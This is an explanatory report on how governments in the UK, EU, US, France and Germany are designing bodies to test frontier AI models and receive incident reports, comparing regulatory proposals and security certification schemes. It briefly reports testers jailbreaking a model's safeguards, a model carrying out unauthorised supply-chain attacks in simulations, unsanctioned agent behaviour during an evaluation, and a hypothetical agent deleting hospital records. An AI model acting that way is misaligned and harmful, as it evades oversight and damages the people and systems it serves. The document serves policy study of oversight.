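# Mandate and staffing of a regulator for frontier AI evaluation and incident reporting

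## What a frontier AI evaluation and reporting body does

A frontier AI evaluation and reporting body is a public organisation that tests the most capable AI models and takes in reports when those models cause harm or come close to it. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since that is a moving target, laws often define them by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, trace this kind of body to a taskforce that the UK government set up in April 2023. The United States announced its own institute that November, and other governments have followed with quite different legal designs. The main bodies in Europe and the United States are:

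- AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation that tests models before and after release and that moved to the Cabinet Office under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the US Commerce Department, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it, that assesses new models. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026.
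- The AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, which joins four existing public bodies without a new legal structure, as Campus France notes.
- DE-AISI, Germany's AI safety and security institute, which started in August 2026 around the country's cybersecurity and network agencies.

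Of these, only the AI Office is a regulator. The other four are technical institutes, although two of them rely partly on agencies that regulate in other capacities.

### Six functions

The work divides into six functions. A body can set standards, meaning written methods and criteria for building or testing models. It can test models itself, receive reports of failures, and investigate failures to find out what happened and why. It can coordinate the response, which mostly means warning the people who can fix a fault or protect themselves from it. It can also enforce rules by ordering changes and punishing refusal.

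Enforcement always takes a legal power. Each of the other five comes in a voluntary form and a compulsory one.

| Function | What a technical institute can do by agreement | What takes a legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Publish guidelines and test methods | Make them binding, or give a legal advantage to developers who follow them |
| Testing models | Test models that developers hand over or that anyone can use | Demand access to a model |
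| Receiving reports | Run a confidential channel | Oblige developers to report, within a set time |
| Investigating | Ask for logs and interviews | Compel documents and penalise false answers |
| Coordinating a response | Warn other agencies and bring companies together | Order someone to act |
| Enforcing | Publish criticism | Require fixes, withdraw a model from the market, impose fines |

Voluntary testing of AI predates the AI institutes. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) gives the example of NIST, the US standards institute, which has tested facial recognition algorithms since 2017 and ranked them by accuracy. Developers submit the algorithms voluntarily. The US AI Safety Institute also relied on voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.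 NIST also drafted voluntary guidelines on the misuse of AI models.

The power to compel makes such a body a regulator. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers, in force since 2 August 2026, as an escalating sequence. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model, then require measures up to withdrawing the model, and it can enforce each step with fines.

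The duty to report falls on the developer, so a law can name a technical institute to receive reports and leave another authority to penalize developers that fail to report. The body that receives reports therefore need not be a regulator, but compulsory reporting requires a regulator to enforce it.

Germany has deliberately separated evaluation from regulation. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, interest groups argued that a clear distance from the regulators would let the institute, DE-AISI, build trust with developers, and the German cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has since confirmed that it will do no regulatory or market surveillance work. The EU, by contrast, placed its AI Safety Unit inside the office that enforces the AI Act, which Kore and Dhawan say creates a direct link between technical evaluation and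 enforcement.

### What the developers hold

In all six functions, the body starts with less information than the developers have. Developers hold the models, employ most of the people who know how to test them, and are usually the first to learn of a failure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry about how developers acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. An outside body needs to know about nearly all of these.

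Expertise is scarce because companies pay far more than governments do. Christoph also says that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

Who can learn about a model's failures depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts it, records of what it did are on the developer's or its cloud provider's servers, and a public body has to ask to see them. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and test it, and the developer may know as little as the government does about what users do with it.

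A technical institute relies on companies' goodwill to work around the shortage. The UK's AI Security Institute says its close collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". This access is valuable and probably more informative than compliance documents, but a company can narrow it at any time. Kore and Dhawan also cite Yeung's argument that AI companies often create cultures that dismiss warnings and hide evidence of unsafe practices. If so, a body that relies on what developers choose to tell it will miss the cases that matter most.

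### One model, from notice to correction

Suppose a developer is training a model more capable than any it has sold, and plans to offer it in the EU, the UK and the United States.

A public body first needs to know that a model exists. Outsiders cannot see a training run, so the developer has to notify the body under a standing agreement or a legal duty. EU law imposes this duty in the European Commission's *Article 52*, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or has high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the regulated class. A useful notice would also give the planned release date, because a test that starts a week before launch can cover little.

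The kind of access testers get determines what they can learn. To measure what a model can do, they want a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, since refusals hide its abilities. To test its safeguards, they need the version customers will get. AISI gets access before release through its arrangements with companies. The AI Office can compel access, but only on certain grounds. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when the documents already gathered are insufficient to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. Before requesting access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fine for refusing. The office can request access through an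 API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model, or to source code. Draft procedural rules reported in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* would add model weights and hosting infrastructure. Article 92 does not require an evaluation before release, so it gives the office a power to inspect models rather than license them.

Once it has access to a model, the body can run a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. Some evaluations are automatic question sets, some give the model tools and a long task to complete alone, and "human uplift" studies measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. In November 2024 the US institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber tasks, and software and AI development. Brookings reports that the institute compared the results with those of three other models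 and found improvement in every area.

A test's result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model might fail to find a flaw in a program when a tester asks once, then find it after the tester supplies a debugger and allows a hundred attempts. A failed test shows only that these testers did not bring out the ability with the tools and time they had. At this stage, the body mostly needs computing capacity and skilled people, along with the developer's own test results and its knowledge of how to get the best from the model. A law can compel the developer to hand over documents more easily than it can compel it to share this knowledge.

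A safeguard evaluation then tests whether the measures meant to stop misuse or misbehaviour work. In the same 2024 exercise, the US researchers used publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, and obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked. Models can also misbehave without a hostile user, which requires separate tests. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For both kinds of test, the body needs to know which protections the developer will ship, including any monitoring that runs outside the model.

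The findings go to the developer, to government and sometimes to the public. They differ from certification, which is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a written standard. A smart card, for instance, can be certified under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. AISI has never offered certification for AI models. According to techUK (2024), the new institute meant its evaluations as early warnings, did not label models "safe" or "unsafe", and kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. One reason for this caution is that a certificate needs a standard, and the science is not yet advanced enough to support one. In late November 2026, AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for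 more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Another reason, which Kore and Dhawan take from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, is that a small change to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

Publication needs its own firm basis. A mandate can provide one by requiring the body to publish, with exceptions for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

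A technical institute cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, and it may publish its findings only after the release. OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model on 5 December 2024, and the US institute published its pre-deployment evaluation on 18 December. A body needs a power like the AI Office's to hold a model back or pull it from the market. It also needs to know whether the released model is the one it tested.

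An incident is an event in which a model, or a failure of the controls around it, causes harm. For example, an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, might delete a hospital's appointment records. If a permission check blocked the same command, the event would be a near miss, one that could have caused serious harm but did not. Investigators could learn almost as much about the agent from the near miss, but a law that covers only actual harm would exclude it. Each statute defines reportable events in its own terms. The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", and California's SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident". Testers can have incidents too. In autumn 2026, AISI posted a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, and an account of the security changes it has made to its testing.

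The developer now has to report the incident. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the EU rule, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". In the hospital case, the office would want to know which version of the model was running, what permissions it had, who was harmed, and whether the same thing could be happening elsewhere. The body must be able to penalise developers that fail to report and keep what it receives confidential, or developers will send as little as they can. The basic reason for such a system, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial harm.

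An incident report is the developer's own account, so to investigate, the body also needs the agent's logs, the instructions it received, any recent changes to the model, and access to the people who made those changes. The AI Office can demand documents and fine a provider for misleading answers. A technical institute without that power can still try to reproduce the failure if the developer supplies the exact version involved, and this may identify the cause faster than a legal demand would. Meanwhile, someone has to warn other hospitals that use the agent and other developers whose agents may have the same weakness.

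Correction might mean a tighter permission system, a new safeguard, further training or withdrawal. In the EU, the provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and Christoph explains that the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. The body should then test the corrected version, which again requires access. Correction is much less effective for a model whose weights are already public, because no order will reach every copy.

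### Why security agencies looked like the model

Governments already had organisations that did much of this for computer networks. ANSSI (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, lists five missions in its activity report for 2025: to defend critical systems and victims of major attacks, to know the state of the art and the threats, to share knowledge and recommendations, to support others in the field, and to regulate organisations, products and services. Applied to AI models instead of information systems, these missions would cover most of the six functions. The agency has begun to extend this work to AI. ANSSI (2025) describes an exercise simulating a cyberattack on an AI system, in which AI professionals and security experts explored what information they would need to share in an incident with significant impact.

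Governments' concerns have also shifted toward security. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers told it to focus on weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Pralle and colleagues read the German National Security Council's founding decision of June 2026 as mainly about the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models.

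Security agencies are only a partial fit for this work, though. A security agency usually tests whether a system can resist an attacker, and it can often specify in advance what counts as resisting. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do in an attacker's hands or on its own initiative, and there is no specification to compare the result with. France and Germany have both given part of the job to bodies other than their security agencies. France's INESIA includes the security agency ANSSI, but also LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory. LNE says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems (LNE, 2025). Germany's DE-AISI starts with the BSI responsible for "security" and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, responsible for "safety".

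## Arguments about who should set standards, test models and enforce rules

France and Germany divided the work among agencies they already had. In the United States and the UK, people are still arguing about what to build, and most proposals follow one of four designs:

- an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026
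- a government testing centre that reviews every frontier model before release
- private auditors that hold a government licence
- a statutory regulator that enforces the rules while a separate public institute does the testing.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside testing before release, and that all three have proposed bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems. The article overstates their agreement. OpenAI's blueprint, published a month earlier, would not let government testers block a release, and the proposals differ on who should employ and pay the testers.

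### An industry-funded body on the FINRA model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation that polices the US brokerage firms that fund it, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI. Any model that scored high enough on the body's chosen benchmarks would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception and attempts to get round safeguards, and would bring in federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake. It would consult developers when writing the early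 tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Under Hassabis's proposal, once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would eventually give an industry-funded organisation the power to block deployment, which OpenAI would deny to a government body. The organisation could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

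The practical argument for the design concerns funding. Hassabis expects the body to need substantial money, mostly from industry, to hire world-class staff and pay for large-scale testing. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) adds the political argument that the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime but might accept an arm's-length body that costs taxpayers nothing. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, as did David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who has generally opposed technology regulation but preferred this to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and which would put the new body under the SEC. The SEC is an unusual home for AI testing, but Kahn notes that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority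 to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

The main objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. This can happen without corruption. A regulator funded by five companies has a reason to avoid quarrels with any of them, and so does an examiner who hopes to work for one of them next year.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares industry funding to how credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them, so an agency that gave harsh ratings could lose customers to a more generous rival. When highly rated securities failed, the public stopped trusting the ratings. I think the analogy fits only part of Hassabis's plan.

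With a single standards body, a developer could not choose a more lenient tester, but it could still threaten to cut the body's budget or restrict access to its models. Nguyen and colleagues would guard against this with one agreement covering both multiyear funding and model access, including access to models used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The credit-rating comparison applies more fully to private auditors whom developers choose and pay.

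FINRA guards against capture by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues describe a weakness they call "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest shift over time and the board's attention moves away from public priorities. Hassabis's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but he does not ask for them to form a majority, as FINRA's public governors do. Even a public majority would do little to stop examiners from being influenced by where they hope to work next.

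The FINRA critics Kahn quotes complain mostly that it has failed to use its powers. A former enforcement chief thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so for high-risk firms, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is hardly neutral. The complaints show that an industry-funded body may not use the powers it is given, but they don't show that a government agency would have been stricter.

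Hassabis also leaves open who decides when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the standards body decides, its funders will have a say in when their own obligations begin. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, accepts the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits. A statute could provide that roadmap by setting a date for the tests to become compulsory, or by naming an official who must decide when they do and give reasons.

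The brokerage model also does not solve the problem of espionage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. They would set the rules for secrecy before the first sensitive finding arrives. Ratings would be public, findings would be shared confidentially with the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified.

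### A government testing centre and the missed deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would assign testing to CAISSI. Congress would make the centre permanent and, once it had enough expertise and staff, require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and found that its force depends on whether the centre meets a deadline. If the centre misses it for lack of people or hardware, developers "should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

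A fair argument for such a rule is that, without a deadline, an underfunded or hostile agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. But the rule also lets models go on sale untested when the centre is busy. Suppose the centre can run two evaluations at once, each takes 30 days, and the law allows 30 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, three of the models will go on sale untested. Making review mandatory doesn't increase the number of models the centre can test, so the requirement is effective only up to the centre's capacity.

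The rule also gives developers bad incentives, because a company might gain by submitting its model when the queue is long or by answering testers' questions slowly. A law could remove the incentive to answer slowly by starting the clock only when testers have working access and stopping it whenever they are waiting for the developer.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. In the example above, one 30-day extension would let the centre test four of the five models. The fifth would still need until day 90, so the extension would reduce the gap but not close it. Closing it would require either enough money and staff for the busiest month of the year or a rule that nobody may release a model until its evaluation is finished.

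Even if the centre finished on time, a developer could release the model against its advice. The developer would have to publish the centre's findings and its own response, and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter testing regime, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. Khan sees value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its customers, but also acknowledges that having no way to block a release reduces safety.

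The argument for a government centre over a private one is that only government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. The centre would also need the developers' methods and some of their people. OpenAI wants the centre to develop its methods with industry, but Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. A public body that uses industry's benchmarks lends its authority to industry's preferences. Khan proposes that the centre publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over the text.

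In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent centre would be harder for an administration to close or redirect, but permanence would not by itself make the centre's reviews compulsory.

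### Private auditors under government licence

Obernolte's other proposal, the FRONTIER Act, relies on private firms. He introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The following month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a rival blueprint in which private auditors would only assist government examiners.

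The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, would also judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate, which is harder than checking whether the developer follows its framework.

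ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also distinguishes compliance from adequacy, but ARI would never let a private body make the final judgment on adequacy. At first, government examiners would do all the examinations. If the regulator certified that enough qualified private capacity existed for a given type of risk, each developer would face one examination by the government and one by an IVO of its choice. In the final phase, two IVOs would do most examinations, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The government would permanently retain some examinations in every field.

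| | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and again above $5 billion and $10 billion | Training above 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Standards | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and reviews them yearly | Regulator sets minimum standards on a fixed cycle and may never lower the level of safety |
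| Auditors | Licensed IVOs assess very large developers | Government examines first; accredited IVOs may join later |
| Auditors' independence | Disclosure of funding, conflict-of-interest rules, loss of licence | Fees pass through a fund the regulator runs; cap on income from any one developer; rotation |
| Emergency powers | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development or use for 45 days, then 90 | Named senior officials can halt work at once; the order lapses after 72 hours unless they go to court |
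| State law | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Federal minimum; states can demand more |
| Duration | No equivalent nine-year limit | Expires after nine years unless Congress renews it |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO applying for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate before granting the licence. The IVO would therefore design the test as well as apply it. The bill's measure of adequacy is also loose for a private firm to apply. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could disagree completely about whether they do. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

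The bill does have a strong answer to the credit-rating problem. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems. The threat works only if someone notices the failure before a disaster reveals it, which is the best argument for ARI's permanent government examiners. They could repeat a sample of the private work and compare the results. ARI would also remove most legal protection from IVOs once the system depends on them.

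Both proposals assume an industry that hardly exists. ARI acknowledges that a healthy market of IVOs has not formed and may never do so, and designed its blueprint to work without one. Khan, writing about OpenAI's similar plan, doubts that private auditors are needed yet. Governments use them when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as in the US scheme for approving cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could start sooner, would not depend on the developers for fees, and could work close to classified information. A mixture may make sense later, because the number of assessments will grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, but ARI's order of construction is more convincing for now.

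The two plans also differ on the compute threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it. ARI would have the regulator adjust the threshold as it becomes less reliable, and in time replace it with a definition based on what a model can do.

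The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan differ mainly in how soon a judge becomes involved. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and offer the developer an expedited hearing, but the first order could last for weeks. Under ARI's plan, officials would have three days to petition a court and would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force for a limited time while the court decides. These requirements protect developers from an arbitrary shutdown, but they also mean that the government must already employ people who understand the model, since it could not otherwise assemble a credible technical case in three days.

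California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would displace the parts that overlap with its own rules. Khan's objection to OpenAI's plan applies here too. If Congress overrides working state laws before the federal system is ready, people will be protected by neither. The bill allows 180 days for the main regulations and a year for the first frameworks. ARI would avoid the gap by letting federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

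Neither plan was law by the autumn. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus that month and that the president still opposed regulation. ARI's plan remains a blueprint, and the group has reserved judgement on any bill until it sees the wording.

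### Which functions to separate

Government testing can still leave a body checking its own work. Under Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary federal review in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. If the NSA sets its threshold for hacking ability too high, its own tests will keep placing dangerous models below it. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. Because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, the centres do not depend on developers' money.

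Nguyen and colleagues go further and propose dividing the work into three parts with separate funding. The specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", would rely entirely on money from outside the industry. Companies would pay for testing tools that any evaluator could use and that would make results comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. For national security, for example, RAND could work alongside a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This division limits the harm industry money can do, because a company that pays for a better test harness has less influence than one that pays the person deciding what counts as a pass.

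One objection to dividing the work is that it takes more time and scatters scarce experts. The federation concedes the extra time and resources but considers them manageable, because the research centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Those advantages address the concern about starting up, but they are less reassuring about individual reviews. Developers would share a model for at most 30 days before its first release to selected partners, and every handover between assessor and agency would use up some of that time. Khan observes that evaluation, standard-setting, certification of assessors and research on measurement all compete for the same few people. Khan was warning against giving one new centre all these jobs at once, but three new institutions would also have to recruit from that pool.

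Separating standard-setting from testing has greater drawbacks than separating enforcement from testing. The people who run tests are usually the first to learn that a benchmark has become too easy or that a new tool changes the results, so a separate standards body would need its own testers or constant contact with testers elsewhere. Enforcement relies more on lawyers and investigators. A government short of experts could therefore separate enforcement from testing without losing much, and keep standards and testing close together while outsiders review the methods and repeat some of the tests. Industry should fund neither standards nor testing. This arrangement would give up some of the independence that Nguyen and colleagues want, in return for tests that keep up with the models.

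### A regulator alongside the testing institute

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended such a division for the UK, with a statutory regulator separate from AISI. The committee praised AISI's work but noted that an institute relying on goodwill cannot be sure of seeing a model before release or hearing about incidents, and cannot make a company act when the two disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access, require incident reports and halt deployment.

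The committee also wanted someone other than the testers to make the decision because it believes government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous procedure, but it has no special authority to decide how much help is too much. ARI reserves judgements of adequacy for government on similar grounds, while the FRONTIER Act would leave much of that judgement to licensed firms.

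A separate regulator might also preserve the cooperation AISI depends on. German interest groups made the same argument for keeping their institute out of enforcement. The difficulty is deciding what AISI should share with the regulator. Developers will treat AISI as the regulator's inspector and tell it less if it hands over everything it learns, but if it hands over nothing, the regulator must repeat the tests with staff it may not have. A law could require AISI to report defined dangers to the regulator and otherwise let it keep developers' information confidential. ARI would impose a similar duty on its examiners, requiring them to report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing rules do not address.

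Legal powers would not solve every problem for the UK, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. The government has nonetheless started to seek such powers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that ministers had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament accepts the clause, it could fill the gap in access before a regulator exists. The UK also lacks a single body to coordinate the many regulators that deal with some harms from AI, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September.

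The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the same concerns on 30 November with four principles: human control, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, where Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation. They did not include a new regulator, but Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. These experts would see far more than an outside tester does, but people who spend years in a company's offices can come to share its view of what is normal. ARI wants standing oversight teams like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks, and would rotate the examiners and restrict them from taking jobs at the companies they examine.

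## What security standards and certification show

All four designs need someone to decide whether a developer or a model has met a standard. Security agencies have made such decisions about computer products for decades, and much of their record is public. Most of that record comes from the Common Criteria, which covers IT products in general, and a US-Canadian programme for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and manage keys.

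### One product, from requirement to certificate

Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1 deletes files so that nobody can recover them. According to atsec's *Our first EUCC certificate*, it was the first product that atsec's certification body certified under the EUCC, the EU's version of the Common Criteria.

A developer seeking a certificate usually starts from a protection profile, which *Common Criteria*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes as the baseline set of security requirements for a class of technology, such as firewalls. The developer then writes a security target, which lists the parts of the product to be examined and what they should do. For a file eraser, one requirement might be that no readable data remains on certain kinds of disk. The evaluators examine only what is in the security target, so the developer has a lot of influence over how demanding the evaluation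 will be.

Next, the developer hires a licensed laboratory. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the work from experience as an evaluator. Evaluators unpack the product and follow the vendor's own guides to set up the exact configuration under evaluation. They run the prescribed tests, look for known vulnerabilities, try to exploit them, and record evidence for every verdict. They spend much of their time attempting things the product should prevent, such as entering a wrong password and checking that the device refuses it for the right reason.

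The laboratory sends a confidential technical report to a certification body, which reviews it, issues the certificate, and publishes a shorter report along with the security target. Blancco's laboratory and certification body both carry the atsec name, so buyers depend on someone else to check that the two are competent and independent of each other. In the EU, national accreditation bodies do part of this by assessing the technical competence of laboratories and certifiers, according to *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

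More than thirty countries have agreed to recognise each other's certificates, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each country. Members must accept foreign certificates only up to a set level of assurance.

### What an assurance level measures

Blancco's certificate is at Evaluation Assurance Level 2, on a scale from 1 to 7. The level measures how thoroughly the evaluators checked the developer's claims, so even a product with modest claims can earn a high level.

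*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases. A version of Windows was certified at level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. The evaluation of a network camera assumed that attackers could not connect anything malicious to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. Both certificates were accurate, but a buyer who saw only the level would not have known which threats they excluded.

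A separate scale for the vulnerability analysis rates the attacker the product should withstand. The EUCC regulation bases its assurance levels on this scale, counting steps 1 and 2 as "substantial" and steps 3 to 5 as "high". Blancco reached step 2. The US scheme has dropped the general levels and instead requires each product to match the protection profile for its category exactly. Patel explains that the vulnerability analysis in such evaluations assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Many buyers of certified products face much more capable attackers.

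Even products certified at high levels have failed. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys. The chips had been certified as resistant to highly capable attackers, and Estonia had used them in its national identity cards. Researchers also defeated a certified PIN-entry terminal by cutting a small hole in its casing and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. According to Patel, such failures happen because evaluators can follow a prescribed process of searching and testing, but that process can't guarantee they will find an unknown flaw.

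### The agencies behind the certificates

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI have long acted as national certification bodies, reviewing the work of licensed laboratories and issuing certificates in their own names. The EUCC is replacing the separate national schemes with one set of rules and also lets accredited private bodies issue certificates. ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) reports that ANSSI issued the first two EUCC certificates in April 2025.

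The EU's experience suggests that a certification scheme for AI might take years to set up. The EU created its certification framework in 2019 and adopted the EUCC in 2024, even though the EUCC could build on the Common Criteria, which had already existed for about two decades. An AI scheme would have no finished standard to adapt. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reports that the EUCC was still the only scheme the EU had adopted, and that schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity had stalled. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed that ENISA should normally have one year to draft a new scheme, according to the Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions and answers*.

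In the United States, a separate body called NIAP runs the Common Criteria scheme. NIST has a larger role in cryptography. It publishes the standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, accredits the private laboratories that test them, and validates the results jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data, so vendors have a strong reason to submit their modules for testing. NIST therefore both sets the standard and verifies compliance, much as the NSA does under the executive order on frontier models that the Federation of American Scientists criticises. But NIST's standard is public and outside laboratories do the tests, so others have more chance to catch NIST's mistakes.

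### Cost, time and queues

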